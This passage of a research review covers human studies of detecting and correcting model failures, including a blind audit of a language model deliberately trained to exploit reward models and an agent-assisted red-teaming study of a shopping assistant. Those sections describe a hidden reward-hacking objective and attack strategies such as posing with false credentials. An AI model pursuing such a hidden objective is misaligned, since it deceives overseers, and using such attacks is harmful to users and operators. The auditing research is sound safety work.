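AuditBench and CHIVE used AI agents in place of people. Experiments with human searchers are smaller, but they show which clues people overlook and which wrong ideas they settle on. The results depend heavily on whether the searchers already suspect what is wrong. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this by giving the same explanations to people who knew which shortcuts a model might use and to people who did not. One of the four authors, Been Kim, had developed TCAV, one of the methods they tested.

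### Knowing what to look for

The researchers planted shortcuts in the training images. For a model that estimates a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, they pasted a hospital's tag, "MGH", only onto the training images of children before puberty. Other versions used vertical stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag. They also planted shortcuts in knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds.

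A model trained on such pictures could still ignore the mark. To check, the researchers took X-rays that the model had placed in another age group, added the tag, and counted how many it then moved into the pre-puberty group. They called a model faulty if more than 85% moved, and sound if fewer than 10% moved for any of the marks.

They then tried three kinds of explanation. A heat map highlights the parts of a picture that most affect the output. TCAV tests a concept that the user supplies. The third method, based on influence functions, lists the training pictures that most affected the model's answer on a new picture.

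An engineer who suspects the tag can check it with any of the three explanation methods. She can make a heat map of a tagged X-ray, collect tagged images to define a TCAV concept, or see whether a tagged X-ray brings up other tagged X-rays from the training data. If she doesn't suspect the tag, she will probably look at ordinary X-rays, which don't contain it, so the explanations won't show anything unusual.

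Computational comparisons supported this. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts. When they supplied only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, the faulty model's scores did not differ significantly from the sound model's. TCAV also had difficulty detecting the blur, even when they tested for it. A variant that cuts pictures into segments and treats each as a possible concept does not require the user to suspect a particular flaw, but it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples.

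Heat maps also highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it. The researchers compared each heat map of a tagged hand X-ray with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a measure on which identical pictures score 1. The faulty model's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, and the sound model's maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that the model used it.

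The researchers recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
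| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only people who used TCAV and were warned about the shortcuts rejected the faulty model. This is true if a rating of 3 does not count as rejection, but the table also shows a weaker effect. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or TCAV scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two equally. The explanations apparently raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model.

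The warning also lowered TCAV users' median ratings of both models by one point, so the gap stayed the same. They may therefore have rejected the faulty model as much because they were more suspicious in general as because they were better at detecting faults. But a median on a five-point scale is coarse and could hide smaller changes.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some of these explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing any two explanation methods on this task. A good score would mean that the explanations contain a usable clue, but it would not establish whether an engineer who wasn't expecting the clue would notice it, which the ratings measure.

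### Shortcuts that the interface names

People can do better when the interface names what the model uses. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, asked 18 machine-learning practitioners to take over a bird classifier from a fictional intern and decide whether it was ready for use. Each had an hour and thought aloud.

The researchers had planted several faults in the training photographs. Every Gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus, and no other bird did, so the model learned to identify the species by the cactus. It recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them. It also learned to identify pine grosbeaks by the red colour of the males, though the females are yellow.

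The interface offered heat maps, a table of which species the model confused, and notes on what an expert would look for. It also described in words which features the model used. Crowd workers had named the things the heat maps highlighted, and a program counted how often each name went with each species. A practitioner could read that the model used "cactus" for most of its Gila woodpeckers, even if she hadn't thought of cacti herself.

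Two thirds of the practitioners found bugs. Participants scored one point for each bug with a sensible repair and half a point for each bug without one, and averaged 3.5 points. One repair several people suggested was to split species such as the pine grosbeak into separate classes for males and females.

The researchers partly prompted these results by raising four particular failures for discussion after the participants had explored on their own. Participants mostly did not think to look for cases where the model gave the right answer for a wrong reason until the researchers nudged them. This is a serious gap, because a model that recognises mergansers by water looks accurate until it is tested on a photo of one on land. Some participants found such cases by accident when they compared errors with correct answers and noticed the background highlighted in both.

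The study also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how many bugs the practitioners would have found from the photographs and the table of errors alone. Three experienced participants found fewer than two bugs, partly because they did not want to search for bugs this way, and the researchers left these three out of their charts. Participants with little experience of computer vision often did not know where to start.

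The explanations also misled people. Some participants assumed that any feature the model used in a correct answer was a proper one, and that any feature it used in an error was wrong. One participant decided early on that the model relied too much on colour, found pictures of several species that seemed to confirm it, and never worked out which colours caused errors for which birds. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Participants could have tested such ideas with the interface's search function, but only half of them used it.

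### Describing a group of errors

A practitioner who believes a wrong description of a model's failures may collect new data or delay a product for no benefit. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, therefore checked whether people's descriptions of failures were true. They studied the natural failures of an object-detection network, rather than planted ones, on everyday photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

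The 15 participants were computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each saw 12 sets of 20 pictures. Red outlines marked the pictures in which the model had missed the object. For each set, participants wrote a description of the kind of picture on which the model seemed to fail. Some sets came from Domino, the slice-finding program that CB-SLICE later outperformed on benchmarks. Others came from a rival program, PlaneSpot, or were random samples of the model's errors. Participants did not know where each set came from.

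To check a description such as "broccoli on pizza", the researchers searched the data for up to 40 pictures that matched it and ran the model on them. They counted the description as correct if the model was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than on pictures of the same object in general.

| Source of the 20 pictures | Correct descriptions | Pictures that fitted the description |
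|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |

Domino's advantage over random errors is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but PlaneSpot's could be. The percentages cover only 136 of the 180 descriptions, because the researchers could not find at least 15 matching pictures for each of the rest. The tools might do better or worse on rare kinds of picture.

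People found the sets from both programs easy to describe, but a description that fitted most of a set was no more likely to be correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two programs' sets. This undermines earlier evaluations in which researchers judged a slice finder by whether its sets looked coherent.

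A clear pattern in a model's errors can mislead people. Suppose a model misses 20% of all giraffes and 20% of giraffes behind fences. If the data includes 200 pictures of giraffes behind fences, the model will miss the giraffe in about 40 of them. A program that displays 20 similar errors could choose all 20 from these. Anyone would describe the set as giraffes behind fences, and the description would fit every picture. But the model misses these giraffes no more often than others. The display would hide this because it leaves out the 160 or so fence pictures that the model got right.

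People also interpreted the same set differently. Three participants saw each set, and for the two programs all three gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time. In 30% of sets, all three descriptions differed. A team could benefit by testing each description as a separate idea, but a developer who works alone and stops at the first plausible description would have only that one to test.

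### Testing an idea as soon as it occurs

Several of Johnson's participants wanted to look up more pictures while writing to check whether their description held. Interactive testing tools allow this. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduces AdaTest, a tool for testing models that process text, which divides the work between a person and a language model.

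Suppose the tester is checking a program that labels customer reviews as positive or negative. She starts with a topic, such as sentences that contain "not", and a few examples, such as "The food was not bad". The language model writes more such sentences, and the tool runs them through the program. She then decides which outputs are wrong, throws out sentences that are unclear or off topic, and sorts the useful ones into groups. These become the examples for the next round, so the suggestions move towards sentences that the program mislabels. Once she has found enough failures, developers retrain the program on them and she starts again, because retraining may introduce new errors.

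In AdaTest, a language model writes many varied tests, which people find tiring to do, and a person judges what the right answers are. Ribeiro and Lundberg report that, in experiments on eight tasks with expert and non-expert users, AdaTest made people five to ten times more effective at finding bugs than the methods then in use did. Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* (2022) adds that people without a programming background can use it.

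AdaVision applied the same idea to images. The user describes a kind of picture in words, and the tool finds matching photographs with CLIP. She marks the model's mistakes, and the next search returns more pictures like those. GPT-3 suggests related descriptions. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports that users found nearly twice as many failures as with a version that searched in the same way but did not adapt. This comparison is more informative than AdaTest's because it separates the benefit of adapting the search from the benefit of having a search engine.

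The failure rates in the groups that users found were also two to three times those in Domino's groups. A search that moves towards errors can make a group look worse than it is, for the same reason a slice finder can. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* offers a partial check on this. A large image classifier was right on 72.6% of examples from the groups users found, and on 91.2% after retraining on the failures. The groups were therefore weak spots, though the classifier got most of their pictures right even before retraining.

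*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes AdaTest++, which gave people more control over the suggestions by letting them ask in their own words for particular kinds of test from the language model. People who used it to examine GPT-3 and a commercial sentiment classifier found failures on 26 topics. The study mainly describes how people form and test ideas, so it does not report a gain that can be compared with those in the other two studies.

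All three tools were built when language models were much weaker, so their gains may differ in size with current models. A current model can write better tests, but it can also make fewer obvious mistakes for testers to find. The more lasting result is that people find more failures when they can act on each discovery immediately.

Some newer tools apply interactive search to a model's internal features instead of its answers. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system and tests it in two worked examples and a user study. A researcher types in a concept and searches for sparse autoencoder features that match it. She can then enter her own text to see whether a feature responds, and change the feature's value to see whether the model's output changes as expected. These checks guard against misleading labels. However, the system helps people validate a concept they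 have already thought of and does not tell them which concept to try, so someone who has never suspected a hospital tag is in the same position as Adebayo's participants who received no warning.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) helps researchers check the labels given to autoencoder features. When language models both write and grade these labels, mistakes can pass unnoticed. DECODE shows a researcher where several independently written labels disagree, and she judges a small number of features by hand. A classifier then extends her judgements to the rest. Three experts used it on 16,384 features to look for incoherent features and inaccurate labels, which are failures of the explanation and not of the language model it describes. This check would help anyone who uses such labels to search for a model's failures, but it does not find those failures itself.

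### A blind audit of a hidden objective

A language model can also have a fault that no single answer reveals. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a model such a fault. Developers often teach a language model what people prefer by using a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. The researchers taught their model about a set of supposed flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. It learned the more general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things it had never been rewarded for.

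Four teams then had three days to examine the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it or what its objective was. Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

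This is good evidence that skilled people can find a hidden objective they have not been told about. It goes further than the experiments on image shortcuts, where most people needed a hint. But the teams knew they were in an auditing exercise, so they had reason to keep looking. Their access also differed in both weights and data, so we can't tell which mattered more. The data may have helped a great deal, because it contained the texts that had taught the model about the flaws. An objective that arose naturally might leave no such documents. Outside auditors also often have no more access than the fourth team had.

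### Agents as assistants to human auditors

Few expert teams have three days to spare, so companies also ask ordinary users to look for failures. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents could help these users. Their system, HAAC (Human-Agent Audit Collaboration), divides an audit into steps and assigns each step to a person, an agent or both.

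The researchers tested it on a shopping assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5. Three agents, which ran on a smaller version of the same model, helped during an audit:

- The Scenario Generator suggests three prompts that might make the assistant fail, each with its reasoning. One suggestion is to say that a relative can't afford her medication and ask which supplements she could take instead.
- The Detector reads the finished conversation, names a type of failure, such as a safety problem or an invented product detail, and rates how serious it is.
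- The Report Generator drafts a few sentences about what went wrong.

The auditor can edit or ignore any of this. She alone decides what to send, whether the attack worked and what goes into the final report.

The participants were 71 students in one university course, most of whom had never tried to break an AI system. Each spent 12 minutes searching for failures with the agents and 12 minutes without them, and about half started with the agents.

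| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 248 | 310 |
| Successful prompts | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure covered per auditor | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Prompts with a failure rated high or critical | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

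The average success rate more than tripled with the agents, but only 30 of the 71 auditors improved. Six did worse, and the other 35 had no success with or without the agents.

The agents also broadened what each person tried. For example, only two people pretended to have professional credentials without help, while at least four people tried each strategy on the researchers' list when they had help. But even without the agents, the group as a whole covered every strategy and type of failure, so a company with hundreds of auditors might gain less breadth than the per-person averages suggest.

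The suggestions explain only part of the higher success rate. Prompts from the Scenario Generator succeeded 19.1% of the time. Prompts that auditors wrote themselves while the agents were available succeeded 12.9% of the time, still about three times the rate without agents. Some auditors said the suggestions had taught them how to attack systematically. But six said their own prompts had begun to follow the same pattern, and one wondered whether seeing examples early had limited their thinking.

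The improvement could also have come from the Detector persuading people that ordinary replies were failures. Park and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the auditor said it was, and nobody unaware of the condition checked the conversations. The Detector flagged 275 of the 310 prompts, or 89%, and several participants complained that it reported too much. Experts who judged the conversations without knowing the condition could separate better attacks from more lenient verdicts.

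### Accepting the agents' work

Auditors largely kept what the Detector and the Report Generator produced. On the 275 flagged prompts, they recorded the same type of failure as the Detector 96% of the time and the same severity rating 81% of the time. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One participant said they had felt connected to the reports they wrote alone but had hardly thought about the ones they wrote with AI.

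This resembles overreliance, though high agreement alone doesn't prove it, because the Detector may often have been right. Auditors recorded only 51 successes in total, so they counted at most 51 of the 275 flagged prompts as successful attacks, but they kept the Detector's label on many of the others. They also rated 133 prompts as high or critical, more than twice the number they considered successful.

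Auditors may have counted an attack as successful only if it produced the particular failure they were aiming for, while the labels recorded anything that went wrong. Or they may have judged the attack themselves, because it interested them, and left the other fields as the agent had filled them in. In that case, the final records overstate how much human judgement went into them, and a count of serious failures would partly reflect the Detector's labels.

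Park and colleagues distinguish between help that gives people material to think about and help that does the thinking for them. An auditor given a suggested prompt still has to try it and interpret the reply, whereas a drafted report already contains a conclusion. The results are consistent with this distinction, but the experiment did not test it separately because auditors had either all three agents or none. The distinction also fits AuditBench, where the most useful tools gave the investigator more answers to examine and did not name the fault.

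Auditors in the test mostly tried single messages, although some failures appear only after a long conversation. The researchers added support for longer exchanges only after the 71 auditors had finished. Because the agents and the shopping assistant came from the same family of models, they may share blind spots that the auditor would not discover through either.

### What practitioners need from an audit

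Park and colleagues then showed the students' audits to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online shopping. In interviews of about an hour, the practitioners tried the tool, reviewed some of the records and explored a dashboard that grouped the results by strategy, type of failure and product.

They disagreed about where to look first. One started with the most frequent failures and asked whether they came from the model itself or from a missing filter around it. Another put privacy, fairness and policy violations first, because her team would have to act on these even if they were rare. A third cared most about severity. No single ranking of failures would have suited them all. But they all needed to see how often auditors had tested something as well as how often it had failed, because five failures in six attempts call for a different response than five in five hundred.

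The auditors also wanted to repeat a successful attack after developers had tried to fix the failure. This requires a record of the exact messages, the context in which the auditor sent them and the reason for calling the reply a failure, not just a written summary. With that record, an attack that one person found by trial and error can become a permanent test.

Finally, the practitioners wanted to examine the auditing agents. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents", where red teaming means attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. They asked when someone had last updated the Scenario Generator's strategies and whether its suggestions were becoming repetitive. If the number of failures falls between two audits, the shopping assistant may have improved, but the Detector may also have changed or the suggested attacks may have gone out of date. Practitioners can tell these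 explanations apart only if they record which version of each agent took part.

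## Experiments in which people correct a model

An auditor who finds that a bird classifier relies on the water in the background still has to fix the model. A concept intervention corrects only one prediction, so a lasting repair has to change the model's weights, either directly or through its training data.

Bontempelli and colleagues suggest first checking which part of the model needs repair. If a model detects both beaks and water but relies on the water, a person only has to correct how it weighs the two. If it detects water but nothing about the bird, changing the weights won't help, and the person has to get the model to learn better concepts.

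### Penalising wrong reasons

Training normally rewards right answers, whatever the model based them on. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty for relying on features that a person has marked as irrelevant. For each training example n, she fills in a mask A, in which A_nd is 1 if feature d (a pixel, for example) should not matter and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

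L = −Σₙ Σₖ y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to class k and y_nk is 1 for the right class. The middle term is new. Its derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities change when feature d changes slightly, and the mask limits the penalty to the marked features. The last term discourages large weights θ.

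Suppose a two-class model gives an X-ray a 0.9 probability of pneumonia, and the brightness of a hospital's tag has a weight of 2 in the model's score. The derivative is (1 − 2 × 0.9) × 2 = −1.6, so the penalty is its square, 2.56, before multiplying by λ₁. If the tag's weight fell to 1 and signs of disease in the lungs kept the probability at 0.9, the penalty would fall to 0.64. Training therefore pushes the model towards unmarked features, if some of them predict the answer.

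The penalty's strength, λ₁, is hard to set. Developers usually choose such settings by accuracy on held-out data, but that data contains the same shortcut, so accuracy may be highest with no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. If λ₁ is much too large, the right answers have little effect on training and the model does no better than guessing.

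In one test, researchers put a grey square in a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of the training pictures but only 55% of the test pictures. With masks over the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained on clean pictures.

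Nobody had to draw the masks by hand here because the researchers knew where they had put the squares. Otherwise, a person would have to draw them. In an experiment with small coloured grids, where either of two rules gave the right answer, the network switched rules only after the researchers had masked about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, but fifty masks were enough when every batch of training examples included some of them.

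Ross and colleagues also tested a method without masks. They trained a model, marked the features it relied on most, trained another model with a penalty for relying on those features, and repeated this several times. An expert can then compare the models and choose the one that relies on the most appropriate features. On the digits, the second model did not rely on the squares, but some later models did.

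### Correcting explanations one at a time

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) made this kind of correction interactive. In explanatory interactive learning, the model picks an example, predicts its label and shows an explanation, such as a heat map. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, they mark that part.

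The system can then apply a penalty like Ross's or create counterexamples, which are copies of the example with the same label and a random value in the marked part. Counterexamples work with any model, whereas the penalty works only with differentiable ones. On pictures of clothing with similar grey squares, test accuracy rose from 48% to 82% with one counterexample per picture and to 85% with either three counterexamples or the penalty. The user was simulated and found every irrelevant feature without making mistakes, so real users would probably achieve less.

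A successful correction can lower a model's test accuracy. On a set of ordinary photographs, a network recognised horses by a source tag in the corner. After training with the penalty, its heat maps no longer highlighted the tag, but its test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Horses in the test photographs had tags too, so using the tag still improved the test score, and a developer who looked only at that score would have kept the uncorrected network.

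People do seem to mind when they can see that a model's reasons are wrong. Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 participants a simulated model that was learning to sort tiny black-and-white grids by a rule the participants already knew. Participants trusted the model less when its explanations showed it settling on a wrong rule, even when all its answers were right. They could not correct the model, so the experiment does not show how well people give feedback on a model's reasons.

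### Pruning concepts

Masks suit a fault with a definite location, such as a tag, but water can be anywhere in a picture. If a model works with named concepts, a person can remove "water" directly. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) made this possible for networks trained without concepts. They measure how much of each concept direction a picture's activations contain, then train a simple weighted sum to compute the answer from those amounts. The directions come from example pictures, as in TCAV, or from CLIP's representation of a word. A person can then set a concept's weight for a class to zero, and the change applies to every later prediction without requiring new data.

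The researchers first deleted known shortcuts. In one of ten cases, every table in the training pictures had a dog next to it, and none in the test pictures did. Deleting the shortcut raised average accuracy only from 65.6% to 68.6%. Much of the problem was that the class lost a large part of its score. If the weights for "table" are 3 for a dog, 2 for a chair and 1 for wood, deleting the dog halves their total from 6 to 3, and the model picks other classes too readily. Doubling the remaining weights restores the total. Rescaling this way raised average accuracy to 75.0%.

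In a user study, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers pruned models without being told what the shortcut was. In each of nine cases, the pictures of one class differed between training and testing. For example, every training picture of a keyboard also showed a cat. Users saw the ten concepts that counted most in favour of the class and chose which to delete. They saw no accuracy results until they had finished all nine cases. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per case.

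| | Concepts only | Concepts plus a direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Random pruning | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Pruning by users | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Greedy pruning | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.4% | 85.6% |

Random pruning deleted the same number of concepts as the user had, but at random, and made the models slightly worse, so the users' gain came from their choice of concepts. Greedy pruning also deleted the same number, but picked each concept by its effect on accuracy in the test setting, which a user could not know. In the models with concepts only, users achieved about four fifths of the gain from greedy pruning. They achieved about half the gain from fine-tuning (training the model further on pictures from the new setting). Fine-tuning is therefore the better option for a developer who has such pictures, and pruning is most useful when she has none.

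Each of the 30 users improved accuracy on average, but only eight improved it in every case. The study measured accuracy only on the class whose pictures had changed, so it doesn't show whether pruning reduced accuracy on the other classes. Because every model had a shortcut to find, the study also cannot show how often people would delete useful concepts from a sound model.

The table's second column shows results for a hybrid model, which adds a direct path from the activations to the answer to make up for missing concepts. Deleting a concept does not remove it from this path. In the ten cases with known shortcuts, deletion and rescaling raised the hybrid's accuracy by less than six points, compared with more than nine for the concept-only model. In the user study, which used a different set of concepts, the hybrid lost much less of the gain.

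*InterVLS* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) lets people turn concepts up or down instead of deleting them. It trains a simple model on 584 named concepts to imitate a larger network. If a user turns a concept up, its new weight must be at least 1.1 times the old one, and if she turns it down, at most 0.9 times. The system then retrains the simple model within those limits. Ten computer science students each tuned the simple model for bicycles and television monitors. All ten got it to outperform the larger network on both, taking an average of seven minutes for bicycles and four for monitors.

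This is weaker evidence than the pruning study. The students saw the score after every change and could keep making changes until it was high enough, and no comparison group made changes at random. The students also repaired only the imitation, so the larger network kept all its original faults.

### Why deletion can fail

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, give two reasons why deleting a concept may not be enough to fix a model. First, the remaining concepts may still carry the shortcut. If "forest" is deleted, the model can get nearly as much information about the background from "bamboo". Second, a model that relied heavily on the shortcut may never have learned to use anything else, so it has little basis for its predictions after the deletion.

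Ordinary retraining does not stop a model from relying on a shortcut, because the shortcut still works on the training pictures. In one model, background concepts such as "forest" and "tree" had helped to identify land birds. After users removed those concepts, the retrained model used "bamboo" instead. In a model that tells cats from dogs, retraining replaced "bookcase" with "bedroom", which is just as good a sign that a picture was taken indoors. Both replacements are weaker versions of the problem Bontempelli and colleagues described, in which a model relearns a forbidden concept in another place.

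Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data before retraining. Its four steps begin after a person marks the concepts she considers irrelevant.

The model scores every training picture for each concept a person marked. If the person marked "beach" and "forest", each picture gets two scores. These scores replace the hand labels that Sagawa and colleagues' method for improving performance on the worst group required.

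**Rebalancing.** The program makes a second copy of the data and shuffles the class labels, so that in the copy a waterbird is no more likely than a land bird to have a beach behind it. It then trains a small classifier to tell the real combinations of concept scores and labels from the shuffled ones. If the classifier gives a combination a probability η of being shuffled, the picture gets the weight

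u = η ÷ (1 − η)

Combinations that are rare in the real data but common in the shuffled data, such as a waterbird in a forest, get large weights in training. The table shows the effect on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds.

| | Training pictures | Weight if backgrounds were known exactly | Average weight from one user's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
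| Land bird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The user's feedback moved the weights in the right direction but not far enough to remove the shortcut. Before weighting, 95% of land birds and 5% of waterbirds had a land background. After weighting, the shares were about 88% and 39%. Exact weights would have made both 74%.

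**Augmentation.** Pictures with low weights mostly fit the shortcut, so the program alters many of them. It might blend a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on a lake and keep the label "waterbird". The model then trains on more pictures of waterbirds with land scenery, which reduces the need to give a few rare pictures very large weights.

The program retrains the model on the altered pictures, using their weights. It retrains the whole network if the concepts are image patches that the network learned itself, as in the PIP-Net design. In a post-hoc bottleneck model, it retrains only the final weighted sum.

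### Results with people and with a language model

Six computer science graduate students marked concepts in both kinds of model. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, averaged over the six sessions. The cat-and-dog pictures come from MetaShift, where the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors.

| | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Post-hoc model, birds | Post-hoc model, cats and dogs |
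|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Rebalancing without augmentation | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deleting concepts helped PIP-Net slightly but badly damaged the post-hoc models. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this is because the post-hoc models used only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net, and so had fewer left to use after the deletion. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that penalises a network for responding to marked image patches, did not improve PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy, which was 71.6% on the birds and 52.4% on the cats and dogs afterwards.

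CBDebug improved all four, but the largest gain is also the least certain. Its 51.9% on the birds has a standard deviation of 16.2 points across the six sessions, so it cannot be distinguished from the 55.6% for rebalancing alone. Sensible concept names also don't prove that the shortcut is gone. After CBDebug, the post-hoc model's main concepts for waterbirds included orange wings, orange eyes and an orange nape. This is an odd description of gulls and albatrosses, so the values for those concepts may reflect something else in the pictures.

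Enouen and Galhotra then replaced the students with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, which judged each written concept by its name. CBDebug raised the post-hoc model's worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 58.3% on the birds and from 84.5% to 87.5% on the cats and dogs, about as much as human feedback had. On the celebrity photographs that Sagawa and colleagues had used, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin lesions, the chance that the model scored a malignant lesion above a benign one rose from 39.3% to 58.0%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model would still be useless to a doctor.

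A language model could replace people here because the judgements required only common knowledge, such as that a forest is not part of a bird. The researchers also told GPT-3.5 to look for background scenery and objects that often appear alongside the target, and told the students about a classifier that treated snow as a sign of wolves. They had also made sure that the post-hoc models' lists included likely shortcuts. Someone repairing a medical model might have none of these advantages.

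### Generating new pictures

Altering existing pictures can make them unrealistic, as when bamboo is blended over a waterbird. Chai, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment*, generate new pictures instead. Their method, AACA, starts with a failed prediction. Interpretability tools and human annotators identify the concept that misled the model and the valid concept it should have used. An image generator then uses this information to create training pictures, and the developers retrain the model on the larger set. If a model missed a cow on a beach because it relied on grass, the developers could add pictures of cows on beaches, roads and snow.

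AACA requires more from people than CBDebug does, because they must say which concepts the model should use as well as which it should not. This helps if the model has not yet learned the valid concept, which deletion cannot fix. Chai and colleagues report significant improvements on real-world datasets with annotations from crowd workers. But the repair depends on the image generator. If the generator was trained on pictures that mostly show cows on grass, it may place cows unrealistically on sand, and the model could learn to recognise the artificial pictures instead of the cows.

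### When the person is wrong

All these methods depend on the person's judgement, and people often disagree. When two students marked the same PIP-Net model, they agreed on 97.9% of the concepts for birds and 82.4% for cats and dogs. For the written concepts in the post-hoc models, agreement was only 51.4% and 44.8%. CBDebug still helped on average, so it can work despite some disagreement about which concepts to remove. Enouen and Galhotra warn that inaccurate feedback can undermine the gains, but they did not measure how much.

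The harm from marking a useful feature as irrelevant depends on what else the model can use. In Ross and colleagues' coloured grids, either of two rules gave the answer, and one of them used the colours of the corners. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the network could still learn the other rule, but it needed more examples to become accurate. When they penalised both rules, it did no better than guessing. Ross and colleagues chose a penalty over a ban partly because people's marks may be imprecise, and a model can still use a strong feature if the penalty is mild.

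Retraining can spread a person's mistake further than deleting a concept does. If someone marks "hooked seabird beak" as irrelevant, CBDebug will give extra weight to waterbirds without such a beak and blend beaks into pictures of land birds, which teaches the model to ignore a useful feature. CBDebug also applies each mark to every class, although a concept can be a shortcut for one class and essential for another. The bird classifier in Balayn and colleagues' study made mistakes because it relied on red to identify pine grosbeaks, which aren't all red, but red may be the best way to recognise a cardinal. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' pruning avoids this problem by deleting a concept from one class at a time.

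A more serious mistake would be to remove something true from the model that people did not yet know. An expert who sees an unfamiliar concept may reasonably take it for a shortcut, and if she corrects the model to match her beliefs, she can no longer learn anything from it on that point. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that even scientific experts do not always know the right reasons for a prediction, and they leave the effects of wrong feedback to future research.

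### A repair in plant science

Nearly all of these gains come from datasets with a known shortcut, because researchers can then test whether the model has stopped using it. Schramowski and colleagues' study of sugar beet comes closest to ordinary use. They photographed discs of healthy and infected leaves at many wavelengths of light and trained a network to detect the infection, which was caused by *Cercospora beticola*, a fungus that produces brown spots. The network reached an average accuracy of 99% across the two classes, which was suspiciously high because only about half the infected samples had visible spots.

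Heat maps showed that the network recognised infected samples by the agar, the jelly on which the discs lay. The agar reflected light differently under infected leaves. Nobody had planted this shortcut, and it would be useless in a field. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers masked everything outside the leaf and retrained the network with the penalty. Its accuracy fell to 95%, and its heat maps now highlighted the leaf, often the spots.

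The heat maps are weak evidence on their own, because the penalty acted on the same internal quantities the maps display. The researchers had no pictures without the shortcut, so they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with a uniform colour.

| Replacement colour | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole picture | 50% | 82% |

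The correction helped with both colours, but much more with one than the other. The corrected network also did worse on the altered pictures than on unaltered ones, where it scored 95%. It may still have used the agar a little, or the artificial backgrounds may have interfered with its predictions.

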